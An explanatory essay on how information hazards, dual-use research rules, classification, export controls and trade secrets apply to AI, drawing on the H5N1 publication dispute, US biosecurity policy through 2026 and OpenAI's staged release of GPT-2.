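# Information hazards, dual-use research, classified information, export controls and trade secrets in AI

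## Five reasons for restricting knowledge, and the test for each

Information hazards, dual-use research, classified information, export controls and trade secrets are five grounds for restricting knowledge, and all five now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The knowledge at issue includes companies' methods for training AI models, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the software flaws that models find. It also includes model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model. Companies, universities and governments withhold some of this knowledge, and they tend to explain why in similar terms, saying that the material is sensitive, dangerous or a matter of security.

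There are five reasons for restricting knowledge, each with its own test. A scientist may fear that a result will help somebody build a weapon. A government may refuse to fund research that others could misuse, or an official may classify a document. Export law may forbid an engineer from explaining a design to a colleague from another country, and a company may want to keep secret what it paid to learn. An argument that meets one test may be irrelevant to another. Because several of the leading AI companies are American, the most important legal tests are those in US law.

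### Information hazards

The broadest reason for restricting knowledge is that it may pose an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk of harm that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The information may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it.

This definition is very broad. Bostrom's examples run from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to a grandfather who gives away the result of a football match, and the explainer *What are information hazards?* stresses that such hazards can be mundane or minor. The definition does not imply that anyone should keep information secret. Bostrom left aside how the harms compare with the benefits of knowledge, and thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

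Bostrom classifies some hazards by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, and mere proof that such a bomb works can be enough to prompt others to try. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has a huge number of methods to choose from, and a discussion that singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress an idea can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable.

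Bostrom's typology sorts the remaining hazards by the kind of harm, and from the start it included much of what the other grounds for restriction protect, including state and business interests. An "enemy hazard" is the risk that an enemy, or a potential one, grows stronger by obtaining information. The standard setting is national security, and military research is a rich source of such hazards because a country that invents a weapon may later face others armed with it. A "competitiveness hazard" is the same risk with a rival in place of the enemy, and it requires no ill will. For example, one job applicant may get the job by knowing more than another. Bostrom defined an "intellectual property hazard" as a special case of this, in which one firm weakens another's market position by obtaining its intellectual property.

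Some of the confusion in AI policy therefore comes from the original concept. A company that calls its best training method an information hazard is using the term correctly by Bostrom's definition, even if only the company is at risk. Listeners will probably assume it means a danger to the public, because writing on biosecurity and AI has concentrated on discoveries that give people dangerous new abilities. Bostrom was aware that hazards depend on a point of view. He observed that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though the rest of us would not call the arrest a risk.

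Bostrom also distinguished development hazards from adversarial hazards. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences whoever holds them, for instance because the technology tends to cause severe accidents or is easy for many different people to abuse. An adversarial hazard is the risk that a particular rival will gain on us. He conceded that the line is somewhat vague and that one technology can fall on both sides of it. Still, it is reasonable to ask anyone who claims an information hazard which of the two they mean.

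Critics have also objected to the word "true" in the definition. Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious, as when people wrongly believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe. A recent objection is that this excludes much of what moves people to act, including fictions, myths and speculative theories that nobody can readily test for truth. They also argue that the restriction undermines itself, because people who look for hazardous truths come to treat "true" as meaning "works in practice" and so attend only to technical recipes. They propose a wider notion of "representation hazards", which covers any belief, model or story whose spread or collapse predictably makes people more vulnerable to harm and includes Bostrom's cases as a special class.

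This is partly right, particularly for the person who has to decide. An editor who receives a supposed recipe for a more dangerous virus cannot check it by making the virus, and a layman cannot tell a sound bomb design from a flawed one. But a definition that included every influential story would help that editor even less. It would also merge information hazards with misinformation, where the usual remedy is to publish more information in the form of a correction. Bostrom's typology already accounts for some error. His "ideological hazard" covers true information that does harm because of what else the recipient believes or fails to understand. For example, a man who obeys a scripture in everything could be harmed by learning, correctly, that it contains a command to drink sea water.

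### Dual-use research of concern

US policy defines a narrower category for the life sciences, called dual-use research of concern (DURC). A notice in the Federal Register (2014) describes "dual use research" as legitimate research whose products someone could also deliberately use for harm. A great deal of microbiology fits that description. DURC is the subset of dual-use research in the life sciences that deserves special attention because the consequences of misuse could be so large.

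The wording has changed since 2012. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, quotes the 2012 policy, which covers life-science research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield something others could "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat. The government adopted that policy while scientists were still arguing over two bird flu papers. In the 2024 version, as given in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, the misuse must need "no, or only minor, modification" of what the research produced. The threat may be to public health and safety, plants (including crops), animals, the environment, materiel or national security.

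This test differs from Bostrom's in three ways. It covers only one branch of science, researchers have to apply it before they have the experiment's result, and it requires that the result could be used for harm with little further work. Bostrom counted the early work on quantum and particle physics among the sources of a development hazard, because it laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. That work would not have fallen under a rule like the DURC definition, because no one could have turned it into a weapon with minor modifications.

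An executive order of May 2025 required US agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to ASPR. The White House has since issued new rules. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes a 12-page document that appears to cover every pathogen, whereas earlier rules used a list. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use.

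Researchers and universities must still identify risky work themselves, but an independent board takes over its review from the funding agencies. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy might prove too lax or too strict in practice. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

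The government controls research under this heading through funding. This does not make the findings secret, and according to 虎嗅网, Congress would have to pass a new law to extend that control to privately funded laboratories.

### Classified information and Restricted Data

Classification is a formal act by an official. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

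- An official with classification authority makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
- The information falls under one of eight headings, which include weapons systems, cryptology, vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official judges that damage to national security is a reasonable expectation if the information gets out, and can identify or describe the damage.

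National security here means the national defence and foreign relations of the United States. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The president, the vice president, and agency heads and other officials whom the president designates can classify information, as can people to whom they delegate that authority in writing.

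For AI, the condition about ownership and control probably matters most. A discovery that a company makes with its own staff and money is not government information, so no official can classify it under the order, however alarming it may be. This changes if the company was working under a government contract. Contractors and grantees who find something they believe should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

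The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security", but this clause doesn't protect basic research that clearly is related. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if combining them reveals a connection that itself meets the order's standards for classification.

Several rules stop officials from classifying too much. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must not classify it if they have significant doubt about whether to do so. They must set a date or event that ends the secrecy, ordinarily within 10 years and at most 25, with a few exceptions such as the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials who knowingly or negligently break the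 rules face sanctions. Unfortunately, no similar rules restrain a company or researcher who invokes an information hazard. Bostrom himself warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Nuclear information has a separate regime. The Obama administration's order leaves "Restricted Data" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines the category by subject, as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or removed from the category. No official has to decide that a given fact is dangerous, and the government doesn't have to own the information, so on the face of the text, a physicist who works out a weapon design alone has produced Restricted Data.

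### Export-controlled technology

Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see classified information. Export controls restrict access by nationality and destination, and they can apply to information that is not classified. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for goods and know-how with civilian uses.

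The regulations cover information as well as physical goods. BIS defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for such things as its installation and repair. This information can take almost any form, including a conversation. "Development" covers all stages before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. The same definitions describe "dual use" items as having both commercial and military or proliferation applications. BIS notes that people also use the term informally for everything under the regulations, although these include purely commercial items. In biology, "dual-use research" refers instead to research that could be used for benefit or harm, and the harm need not be military.

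BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing or telling the person can be enough. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. The rule covers source code, the form programmers write and read, but not object code, the form machines run.

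An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99.

Two exclusions matter a great deal for research, and one of them covers published material. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published", and so falls outside the regulations, once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. So is sending a manuscript to a journal's editors and reviewers, provided the author intends the contents to become public if the journal accepts it. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software, or files that a machine can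 use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

The other exclusion covers what arises from "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. It applies before publication if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. Under a note to the rule, once a researcher or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the result becomes subject to the regulations, provided it falls within their general scope.

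Under that note, a company that keeps a technique secret, even for purely commercial reasons, may make it subject to export controls under national security law.

### Trade secrets

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of Title 18, covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information in its federal definition of a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, shortens part of this to a requirement that the information be "actually secret".

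The definition of a trade secret does not depend on whether the information is dangerous. A soft drink recipe and a process for making nerve gas can both qualify under the same test.

Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The statute does not mention them, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. Suppose a laboratory has spent a year and many millions of dollars learning that 30 promising ways of training a model do not work. A competitor with the list would avoid spending the same time and money, so the list has economic value that depends on the competitor not having it. This is a problem for safety research, because other laboratories may need a record of what went wrong.

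Trade secret law protects the owner only against someone getting the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. The law expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from improper means, so a rival is not liable if it takes apart a product it lawfully bought or develops the same idea independently.

### The tests compared

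Restricted Data has its own row in the table because it differs from other government secrets on almost every point.

| Ground | Who must be at risk of harm? | Who decides? | Must the information be true? | Does publication end the restriction? | Does it bind someone who finds the same thing independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Anyone, including one firm or one state | Whoever holds the information | Yes | No; publication may bring the harm about | It has no legal force, but the risk is the same |
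| Dual-use research of concern | The public, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security | Researchers and their institutions, then government reviewers | No such condition; the test is a forecast | No; the rules attach to the research | Only if that person's own research comes under the policy |
| Classified information | US defence or foreign relations | An authorised official | No | A leak does not; official declassification does | No, unless the US government owns or controls that finding too |
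| Restricted Data | No finding of harm needed; the subject matter settles it | Congress, through the Act; officials can take data out | No such condition | Not by itself | Yes, on the wording of the Act |
| Export-controlled technology | No proof of harm in the single case; the list reflects security and foreign policy | BIS writes the rules, exporters apply them | Not stated, but it must be "necessary" to make or use something | Yes, with exceptions for some encryption software and firearm files | Yes, if unpublished and within US jurisdiction |
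| Trade secret | Nobody; secrecy must have economic value | The owner, and a court in a dispute | Not stated, but it must have value | Yes, once generally known, though the leaker may be liable | No |

The grounds differ most in how publication affects them. Publication ends a trade secret and can take technology outside the export regulations, but it is what someone worried about an information hazard wants to prevent. A researcher who posts a dangerous but unclassified method on a public website will usually have solved any export problem and made the hazard as bad as it can be. (The exception for firearm files is a rare case where the export rules treat publication itself as the danger.) Under the 2009 order, a leak does not automatically declassify information. The export rules' exclusion for published material covers only unclassified technology, so it does not apply to a leaked military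 secret either.

Whether information is true matters less in classification law than in Bostrom's account of information hazards. A mistaken intelligence assessment can be properly classified, because disclosing it might reveal how the government gathers information or what it has failed to notice.

Independent discovery may cause AI companies the most trouble, because several of them work on similar problems at the same time. A company that finds a method first has no trade secret claim against another that finds it independently. Ordinary classification does not bind the second company either, if it has no obligations to the government. Export rules, however, cover all items in the United States, regardless of who thought of them first. If the method is hazardous, preventing harm now depends on the discretion of both companies.

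### An invented example: a cheaper way to train a model

In an invented case, engineers at a private company in California find a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability. A 100-day training run that would have needed 20,000 chips now needs 10,000. The company paid for the work itself and tried 40 other methods that failed. One of the engineers is a foreign national on a temporary work visa.

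The method is an information hazard only if it works, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information. If the result was a fluke of measurement, it falls outside the definition, although rivals who copied it would waste a good deal of money. If the method does work, it is almost certainly an information hazard. The company may lose its lead over its competitors, which is an intellectual property hazard, and a hostile state may get more from the chips it has, which is an enemy hazard.

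Whether the method creates a development hazard depends on what the model can do. Cheaper training harms hardly anyone if the model drafts insurance letters. But if it breaks into computer networks, the method doubles the number of such models that a fixed stock of chips can produce, and lets groups with half the budget train one. Anyone who reads even a bare announcement of the method learns that the saving is possible and worth looking for.

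The method is not dual-use research of concern (DURC), because it is not life-science research. It also would not fit easily if the DURC definition were extended to computing. The method is more than a minor modification away from a significant threat, because a person who has it still needs chips, data, engineers and a harmful purpose.

No official can classify the method under the executive order, because the government does not own or control it and did not commission it. If the Defense Department had paid for the project, an authorised official could classify the method as a technological matter relating to national security, provided the official could describe the damage that disclosure would do. The method is not Restricted Data either, unless the work also produced data on nuclear weapons or materials.

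Export law is harder to apply. A model is software, and a method of training one looks like information for its development. A lawyer might reply that the method is not "necessary" for that development, and so is not technology, because the old way still works at twice the cost. If the method counts as technology, whether the regulations apply depends on whether the company intends to publish it. If it does, and has accepted no restriction on publishing, the result may qualify as fundamental research and stay outside the regulations even before the paper appears. The regulations do apply if the company decides to keep the method to itself, and explaining it to the engineer on the visa is then a deemed export. Whether that requires a licence depends on how the method is classified on the control list and on the engineer's country.

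The method is a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to protect it, such as limiting access and requiring confidentiality agreements. The record of the 40 failures is probably a trade secret too.

Suppose that a second company, in Texas, independently develops the same method six months later and posts it online. The trade secret is gone, and the Californian company has no claim against anyone. The export rules no longer apply to the published method, so the engineer's visa doesn't matter. If the method helps people build a model that breaks into networks, the hazard is now greater than it ever was while the law restricted the method.

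## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2015

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people because their airways are similar. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its manuscript to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. American advisers treated the manuscripts as dual-use research of concern (DURC), and the Dutch government treated Fouchier's as an export.

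Much of the alarm came from how often the virus had killed the people it infected. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites 860 confirmed human infections since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, because they leave out unconfirmed infections. The damage had been limited because the virus did not pass reliably from one person to another.

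By Bostrom's definition, the manuscripts were an information hazard if their methods worked, regardless of the benefits of publishing. But if the manuscripts were withheld, health officials who monitor flu in birds would not know which mutations to look for.

### The American review

Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review of the manuscript. The NIH then referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details others would need to repeat the experiments. Its chairman, Paul Keim, wrote in *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) that the board had followed its usual procedure for identifying dual-use research of concern (DURC). The government endorsed the advice and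 sent it to the researchers and the journals.

The advice had no legal force. American law did not prevent scientists from publishing such work themselves on the internet, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan to give authorised researchers the full details, but there was no system for deciding who qualified or for delivering the material. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said this was why the journal's default was to publish in full.

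Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 also favoured full publication, after a review of safety and security, and saw no value in a redacted version. The Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to parliament, pointed out that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The board's standard was that scientists should communicate results freely unless someone could directly misuse them to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. It recommended publication even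 though it found that both papers still raised DURC concerns.

The majority thought that Fouchier's data were not "immediately enabling", because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought that the data would enable misuse in the near term, and that the modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain. Both groups had read the same manuscript and questioned the same authors. As for benefits, the majority expected the mutations to help with monitoring, while the minority doubted that existing monitoring could catch a new strain in time and feared that these mutations would distract from more important ones in nature. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that Francis Collins, the NIH director, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice.

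Officials could have tried to classify the papers, but they had little legal support for doing so. US policy since 1985 had been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and the 2009 executive order protects basic research from classification unless it is clearly related to national security. Officials might have argued that this work was clearly related to national security, and that the government had commissioned it by funding it.

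The practical objections to classifying the papers were probably stronger. Fouchier had already described the result at a conference, and the more contested manuscript came from a Dutch hospital. Only people with a clearance can receive classified information, which would have excluded most health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating. The board's majority feared that even redaction would make the United States appear to be withholding useful health information from its partners. The board was, however, to receive a classified security briefing before it voted.

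### The first DURC policy

In February 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported in *NSC wants rules on research that could lead to biological weapons* (2012) that the government planned grant guidelines that would let agencies delay or restrict publication. The DURC policy came out in late March, as the board was meeting. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the policy applied to work with 15 biological agents and toxins, and only to certain types of experiment, such as making an agent more lethal or transmissible.

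In 2004 the US National Research Council had already listed seven kinds of experiment with weapons potential: defeating a vaccine, conferring resistance to useful antibiotics, increasing virulence, increasing transmissibility, changing which species a pathogen infects, evading diagnosis, and enabling weaponisation. The molecular biologist Lynn Enquist, a board member, said that the H5N1 work clearly belonged among these "experiments of concern", according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Insiders Speak Out*.

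The policy required a review and a plan to reduce the risks. Reviewers could conclude that the government should classify the research or stop funding it. But labeling research DURC did not make it secret, because an official still had to meet the separate conditions for classification. Withdrawing a grant would not prevent the publication of a finished manuscript. The policy could have helped most when Fouchier applied for funding.

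### The Dutch export licence

Slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, describe an export licence as "the only instrument available" to the Dutch government. The legal basis was a 2009 EU regulation on dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses. It controlled highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, among other listed items, and the information necessary to develop or produce them. Sending that information electronically outside the EU counted as an export. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, no European government had required a licence for a scientific manuscript before.

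CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he was convinced the work didn't need one. The penalty for exporting without a licence was up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. On 23 April 2012 the government brought together thirty experts, this time including specialists in security and non-proliferation. Fouchier then applied under protest, and the minister granted the licence on 27 April. American editors and advisers had by then had a version of the manuscript for about six months. *Science* published the paper in June.

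The US exclusion for published material covers submitting a manuscript to a journal. Under the Dutch reading of EU law, however, sending the manuscript to *Science* was itself an export that required a licence.

Erasmus went to court over the principle, citing the regulation's exceptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the study went beyond known methods and that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reported. The court read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation's purpose was to stop the spread of weapons, and said scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic.

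That last point is strong, since nearly any applicant could call a project basic. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier himself sometimes described the work as fundamental and at other times as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. But the court's reasoning could apply to a great deal of biology. Fouchier estimated that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need licences across the EU.

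The appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the research was basic or whether it needed a licence. The court found that Erasmus had suffered no damage, because it had received the licence it applied for, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. Van der Bruggen said that researchers generally assumed they still had to ask for a licence. A scientist who wanted a ruling on the principle would have to go to court before applying.

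The licence requirement depended more on the list and the destination than on the danger. Fouchier noted that the ruling did not apply to H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China that year, because it was not on the list. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although people anywhere could read it within minutes. Harm mattered only at the second stage, when the minister weighed the risks of publication against health and the freedom of research.

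Enemark objected that the regulation left governments only two choices, censoring a manuscript or allowing its full publication, and proposed a third, a permit to send the complete findings to a list of named recipients. The Dutch government had already done something similar before the February meeting in Geneva, when it issued a licence, under strict conditions, for discussing the details with a small circle of health experts. An export licence is quite well suited to controlling who receives information, but publication in a journal has no list of recipients.

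Throughout the dispute, people confused two meanings of "dual-use", one applying to export-controlled goods and the other to research. Pandora Report's *New developments in legal battle over H5N1 research* (2013) said that the Dutch government had demanded a licence after classifying the work as dual-use research of concern (DURC). The licence actually depended on the EU's export list, and DURC was an American research category. The Dutch academy, KNAW, noted in its advice to the government that the licence came from rules on dual-use goods, but ministers then asked the academy how to judge dual-use research.

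The Dutch government admitted in September 2012 that it had no policy for such research at the application, laboratory or publication stage. Van der Bruggen and other advisers wanted a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in 2014 and left the matter to its export control and biosecurity offices.

### Why rules for materials work badly for information

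Lewis and colleagues argue that this was more than a gap in Dutch law. Security rules in biology grew up around physical materials, which officials can list, lock up and inspect. Information is harder to sort because most of it has good and bad uses, and dangerous knowledge often builds in small steps on already public work. The danger also depends on who might use the information. A finding may be useless to a lone terrorist but valuable to a state with laboratories, though a sophisticated state may be able to discover it anyway.

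Secrecy can also backfire. In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins reportedly failed against it. This limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed. Trying to suppress a finding that is already famous may be worse still, because the controversy draws more attention to it, which Bostrom called an attention hazard.

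Their first proposal is to predict which work may produce hazardous information before anyone does it. The H5N1 case supports this, because NIH had funded Fouchier to find out whether the virus could become airborne. The answer may have surprised the team, but NIH knew the question years before the manuscript existed.

The second proposal is to ask how much the information would help good and bad actors beyond what they already have. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. This test applies to Fouchier's defence that the methods were already in the literature. Enemark replied that a paper also gathers scattered knowledge and explains it clearly, so a reader needs less time and skill. However, a written method does not pass on the practical know-how of a good laboratory.

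Third, scientists should disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They might check who gets access, for example, or avoid drawing attention to a possible misuse. This is hard to apply to H5N1 because the threat could also come from nature. Publishing the mutations helps a would-be attacker, but withholding them makes it harder to spot the virus if it evolves by itself.

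These proposals are sensible, but they would not have settled the vote in March 2012. Board members were already comparing the benefits with the risk of misuse, and they disagreed about what the viruses could do. The proposals also leave open who should decide when a researcher and a government disagree. Their main advantage is that a funder can redesign or refuse an experiment before there is any result to suppress.

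### "Information hazards of concern"

RAND, an American research organisation, later tried to manage information directly, with guidelines for its own biosecurity centre. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) start from Bostrom's definition, then define a narrower "information hazard of concern". They take its threshold from the 2024 US policy on DURC and call their definition synonymous with the policy's.

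Under the guidelines, researchers score a hazard for probability and impact on five-point scales, and the scores place it in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Reviewers can recommend publishing without restriction, publishing with sensitive methods or data left out, or, in rare cases, stopping the project.

Borrowing the DURC wording helps because Bostrom's concept is so broad that an institution that reviewed every information hazard would never finish. The new term covers only serious threats and uses words that biosecurity officers already know. It also makes it harder to pass off a company's competitive worries as a danger to the public.

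But DURC is a kind of research, while an information hazard is a risk from spreading knowledge. An experiment may be DURC because it could produce a dangerous organism, even if the written results teach nobody anything new. Atanda and colleagues partly recognise this difference. They say an information hazard can be a product of DURC, and they leave out the technologies and products that the DURC definition covers. They also want their framework to cover work beyond the government's list of dangerous pathogens, including AI in biology.

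The phrase "no, or only minor, modification" excludes information that Lewis and colleagues worry about, such as a result that solves the hardest part of a problem but leaves other parts unsolved. It would also exclude most idea hazards. Fouchier's announcement in Malta said that an airborne H5N1 virus was possible, which might encourage someone to try to make one, but a listener couldn't have misused that fact without much more work. A reviewer who checks only for hazards "of concern" would probably have allowed the announcement and objected only to the methods. That may be the right decision, but it follows from a threshold written for research oversight, not from the concept of an information hazard.

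Readers may also mistakenly think that a federal rule backs the term. RAND's guidelines are voluntary, and the government has since replaced the policy that their definition came from.

### US policy from 2014 to late 2026

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded. A second policy in 2014 set duties for universities and other institutions, and separate guidance in 2017 dealt with pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In 2023 the NSABB concluded that these policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. The 2024 policy combined DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in one framework, but the executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it.

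The replacement is the July 2026 policy, and the previous section described its new review board and funding penalties. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out two categories of research. "Dangerous gain-of-function" research covers seven kinds of experiment when they could have serious consequences for society, and the government will no longer fund it. "International research of concern" covers work in certain countries or by certain foreign institutions, and risky work in countries with inadequate oversight. The policy also bars federal money for research involving countries or entities of concern.

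The new policy drops the list of pathogens but keeps much of the old list of experiments. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists outcomes that include undermining vaccines, increasing transmissibility and changing which hosts an agent infects, all of which were on the 2004 list. A new version of Fouchier's experiment would probably get no federal money. The second category is closer to export control because it depends partly on where the research happens and who does it.

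ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists "safeguarding knowledge" about high-risk experiments among its aims, but says the government does not intend to impede publication of basic or applied research. The policy gave the government 90 days to set up the review board and agencies 120 days to publish guidance, which put both deadlines in autumn 2026. Work that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stays paused until its own requirements are in place.

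ASPR calls the policy a single, clear standard. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation disagree and fear that its vague wording will cause more confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Frequent changes have also added to the confusion. In *Fauci hearing fact-check*, Gounder (2026) counts six rewrites of the US definition of gain-of-function research in thirteen years.

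These rules have so far applied only marginally to purely computational work. The U.S. government's 2024 policy placed computer models of biology outside its scope and offered only voluntary guidance on them. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* quotes the 2026 definition of life-science research, which includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. But NIH describes dangerous gain-of-function research as research "with a biological agent", so a design that exists only on a computer does not obviously qualify, though making the organism would.

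According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy does not prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI.

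## Decisions to withhold AI research, 2018 to 2025

The AI laboratories that withheld research between 2018 and 2025 made the decision themselves, whereas the H5N1 researchers had to deal with a funder, an advisory board and, in the Dutch case, an export office. Each time, a laboratory finished some work and kept part of it back, but the reasons differed. OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would misuse a text generator. Two organisations working on AI safety feared that their ideas would speed up AI development. OpenAI later cited both safety and competition, and Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules to stop competitors from benefiting.

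### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could produce a page or more of coherent prose, although a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, spam and phishing.

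OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment, and said that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the model. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

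In May the experiment became a "staged release", in which OpenAI would publish larger and larger versions and assess the effects after each one. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are roughly the same as its weights. OpenAI later gave slightly higher counts for the same models, so two sets of figures are in use.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters, as first announced | Parameters, as later restated | What OpenAI did |
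|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Released the model to the public |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Released it to the public, and shared the two larger models with selected partners |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | Released it to the public |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | Released it to the public with its code |

OpenAI released the full model almost nine months after the announcement, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that day. By then OpenAI had some evidence about the risks. In one Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 articles. In a later Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter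 version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism.

Detection was too inaccurate to be much of a defence. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a website gets a million posts a day and machines write 1% of them. A detector with 95% accuracy on both human and machine text would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990 posts.

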